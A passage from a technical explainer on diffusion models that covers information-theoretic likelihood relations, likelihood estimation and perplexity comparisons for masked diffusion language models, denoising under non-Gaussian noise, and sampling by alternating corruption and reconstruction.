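They call this the I-MDCE relation, for "minimum denoising cross-entropy". In the coin example, one visible token is enough to reveal the pair. Both tokens are hidden with probability λ², so I(λ) is 1 − λ² bits. Its derivative is −2λ, which equals −mdce(λ)/λ because mdce(λ) is 2λ². A pointwise version also holds, and integrating it gives −log p(x) for a single text.

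Their I-MDSE relation covers any corruption in which a discrete value jumps at random to other values as time passes, for example by turning into a random token. The network now estimates ratios p_t(y)/p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of the corrupted data at time t, x is the current value and y is a value that it could be changed to. The training target is the same ratio computed for one known clean value. If the target is r and the estimate is s, the loss is

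r log(r/s) − r + s

weighted by the rate of the corresponding jump. This loss is zero when s = r, and the estimate with the lowest average loss is the posterior average of r, which equals p_t(y)/p_t(x). The mutual information falls at a rate equal to the minimum total loss, "minimum denoising score entropy" or mdse(t):

dI/dt = −mdse(t)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the usual training losses measure log probability exactly and don't just bound it, which is true for the best possible predictor. With a trained network, the masked loss is again the average over orders, and so an upper bound. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) extends the relations to learned models.

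The relations also give a practical estimator that avoids the integral over λ. For a text of L tokens, it draws the number k of tokens to hide with probability proportional to 1/k, hides a random set of that size, and multiplies the summed loss by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L. In the coin example, both coins are hidden a third of the time, with a loss of 2 bits, and the loss is zero otherwise. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an average of 1 bit. Each random set requires one run of the network. Jeon and colleagues credit similar formulas to earlier work on the bound.

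They tested the estimator on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. With 128 random sets per text, its variance was 11.6 on one collection of questions, compared with 71.0 for an estimate that used random values of λ. To compare two answers to the same question, they hid the same positions in both, which reduced the variance of the estimated log ratio about sevenfold.

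The accuracy test used artificial DNA with known probabilities. One network learned from a million samples of 128 possible sequences, each eight letters long. Another learned from five million letters in which each letter depended on the previous four, and then estimated the probability of 16 letters given the 16 before them. In both cases the estimates closely matched the true probabilities. These distributions are simple enough for a network to learn almost perfectly, so the test does not show how tight the bound is for natural language.

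Jeon and colleagues also found that LLaDA gives text written by another model, Llama 3.1, a higher average probability than real Wikipedia text. They suggest that Llama 3.1 may have influenced LLaDA's training. Another possible explanation is that language models often produce more predictable text than people do, just as simple images are more probable than detailed ones.

### Masked diffusion and left-to-right models

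A left-to-right model uses a single order, so its log loss is exact. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, point out that comparing this loss with the masked bound is unfair, because leading masked models usually reveal tokens by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token the network is most confident about, rather than at random. The rule determines the order for a given text, so we can replay that order with the true tokens and add up their log probabilities to get the exact log loss of the generator people use.

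Perplexities on the One Billion Word benchmark, a standard collection of news sentences, are:

| Model | Published figure | Exact, with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| D3PM (2021) | 82.3 | |
| SEDD (2024) | 32.7 | 31.5 |
| MDLM (2024) | 31.8 | 29.0 |
| BD3-LM (2025), blocks of four tokens | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| ARMD (2026) | 22.4 | |
| Left-to-right Transformer | 22.8 | |

MDLM's disadvantage against the left-to-right model falls from 0.33 to 0.24 nats per token when Turok and colleagues replace the bound with the exact value. Part of the drop comes from using a different generator and part from removing the slack in the bound. BD3-LM generates blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion only within each block. ARMD, the model from *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), also combines left-to-right generation with masked diffusion, and slightly beats the left-to-right baseline.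 The remaining disadvantage of purely masked models probably comes in part from having to learn to predict tokens in every order.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in training computation, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, Turok and colleagues found a loss of 2.44 nats per token for left-to-right models. For masked models, the bound on the loss was 2.90 and the exact value was 2.83. Using the exact value instead of the bound reduces the computation masked models need to match left-to-right models from about 16 times as much to about 9 times.

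The order also affects LLaDA's accuracy. On six multiple-choice tests, it chose the right answer 54.3% of the time when Turok and colleagues ranked the answers by the random-order bound, 56.8% when they used the confidence rule and 58.5% when they went from left to right. If LLaDA's predictions were all conditional probabilities of one distribution, the order would make no difference. The network therefore corresponds to several distributions, as an imperfect Gaussian denoiser does.

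Revealing several tokens at once changes the distribution further, since the network predicts each hidden token separately. The two coins always match in the data, but if the network reveals both in one step, they disagree half the time, even if every prediction is perfect. The KL divergence from the data is then 1 bit. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues observed "stuttering", or repeated words, in models that fill in many tokens in parallel.

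A model with worse perplexity can still be more useful. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1.7 billion parameters. Uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, had worse perplexity than masked and left-to-right models but solved more of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

### Other noise on continuous data

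For continuous data with non-Gaussian noise, the score of the noisy data is still a posterior average. If y = x + noise and the noise has density g, then

∇log p(y) = E[∇log g(y − x) | y]

where p(y) is the density of the noisy data. For Gaussian noise, the expression in brackets is (x − y)/σ², which is linear in x, so the posterior mean is all we need. For other noise, we generally need the whole posterior distribution.

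Laplace noise on single numbers has density proportional to exp(−|y − x|). The gradient inside the average is +1 when x is above y and −1 when x is below. The score is therefore the posterior probability that x is above y minus the probability that it is below, so the score is zero when y is the posterior median. If the data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the posterior mean is 0.76 for every y above 1. The denoiser's correction, which is the posterior mean minus y, is −2.24 at y = 3 and −4.24 at y = 5, but the score is −1 at both.

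*Energy-Tweedie* (Leban, 2025) gives such formulas for a broad class of noise, including Student-t noise, whose tails can be so heavy that it has no mean. It also matches each noise density to a scoring rule, which grades a predicted distribution against the actual outcome. If we grade the posterior distribution of x against y and differentiate the grade with respect to y, holding the posterior fixed, we get the score up to a constant factor. Under the rule for Gaussian noise, any prediction with the correct mean gets the best average grade, whereas under the rule for Laplace noise, only the correct distribution does.

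The score can no longer be read from an ordinary denoiser, but a researcher can still estimate it by training a network to draw samples from the posterior and averaging ∇log g(y − x) over them. They can also train a network to predict ∇log g(y − x) directly with squared error. The best output of that network is the posterior average, so Vincent's argument for denoising score matching also applies to this target.

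For some noise that isn't additive, the posterior mean still has a simple formula. Suppose y is a count, such as the number of photons that reach a pixel, and follows a Poisson distribution with mean x. The probability of y given x is then e⁻ˣxʸ/y!. Multiplying by x gives (y + 1) times the probability of y + 1, and averaging over x gives

E[x|y] = (y + 1) P(y + 1)/P(y)

where P is the distribution of the observed counts. This is the formula that Robbins found in 1956. The ratio of neighbouring probabilities replaces the gradient of the log density. If x has an exponential distribution with mean 1, P(y) halves with each additional count, so the best estimate is (y + 1)/2.

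Poisson and Gaussian noise both belong to the exponential families, in which the density of y given x has the form h(y) exp(x·y − A(x)) for a suitable choice of the parameter x. For continuous y, differentiating the log density of the noisy data gives

E[x|y] = ∇log p(y) − ∇log h(y)

Leban credits formulas of this type to Efron. They give the average of the parameter x in this form, which may not be the quantity one wants to restore. For Poisson noise, for example, x is the logarithm of the mean count.

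Atar and Weissman (2012) also derived an information relation for Poisson noise. If y is a Poisson variable with mean γx, the mutual information between x and y grows with γ at a rate equal to the minimum average of x log(x/a) − x + a, where a is the estimate of x. This loss, which also appears in the I-MDSE relation, replaces the half squared error of the Gaussian case. Bhattacharya, Gorle and colleagues (2025), in *ItDPDM*, use Poisson noise in a diffusion model for non-negative discrete data such as symbolic music.

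### Alternating corruption and reconstruction

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao, Alain and Vincent, 2013) proves a different theorem, which covers almost any random corruption and doesn't involve a score. It concerns a sampling process that starts from any data point, corrupts it, draws a reconstruction from the learned distribution of clean data given the corrupted version, and repeats these steps on the reconstruction. If the learned distribution converges to the true posterior as the training data grows, and the process can reach every part of the data from every other part, the distribution of its samples converges to the data distribution.

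In the main step of the proof, x is drawn from the data distribution and corrupted to give y. Replacing x with a new draw from the true posterior p(x|y) leaves the joint distribution of x and y unchanged, so the new x also has the data distribution. The condition that the process can reach everything ensures that the data distribution is the only one the process leaves unchanged.

The reconstruction has to be a random draw from the posterior. In the example with data of variance 4 and noise of variance 1, suppose we return the posterior mean, 0.8y, each time. Each round then changes the variance from v to 0.64(v + 1), and it settles at 1.78. Drawing from the posterior adds the posterior variance, 0.8, in each round, so the variance settles at the correct value, 4. Reverse diffusion needs only the mean because the posterior for each of its tiny steps is approximately a bell curve of known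 width. After a large corruption, the posterior can have any shape, so the mean may not be enough to draw from it.

When several tokens are hidden, they must also be drawn jointly. If two coins always agree, predicting each separately when both are hidden would produce pairs that disagree. Hiding one coin at a time avoids this, but then the process never switches between heads-heads and tails-tails. If the coins disagree 1% of the time, switching takes about 200 steps on average. The theorem guarantees the right distribution only in the long run, and McAllester notes that Gibbs sampling is too slow to reach it for language. It seems practical for translation, since the original sentence leaves far fewer plausible outputs.

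### Deterministic corruption

Blurring without noise removes the link between denoising and probability. A blur that weakens every frequency without eliminating any is invertible, so the best restoration has zero error. The inverse is the same for photographs, static or any other data, so it contains no information about which images are likely.

If the corruption destroys information, for example by replacing each block of pixels with its average, the best restoration does depend on the data. It is the average of all the clean images that share the same corrupted version, weighted by their probability. However, it does not show how common each corrupted version is. If the corruption always hides the second of the two coins, a perfect restorer copies the first, and the odds of heads-heads remain unknown. Alternating corruption and reconstruction does not help, because every reconstruction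 has the same corrupted version as the image before it.

One remedy is to learn the distribution of the corrupted data separately, which is easy if the corruption leaves only each image's average colour. Another is to add Gaussian noise after the blur. If the blur is invertible, this is the coloured-noise case that Zilberstein and colleagues treat, and the best denoiser again determines a score.
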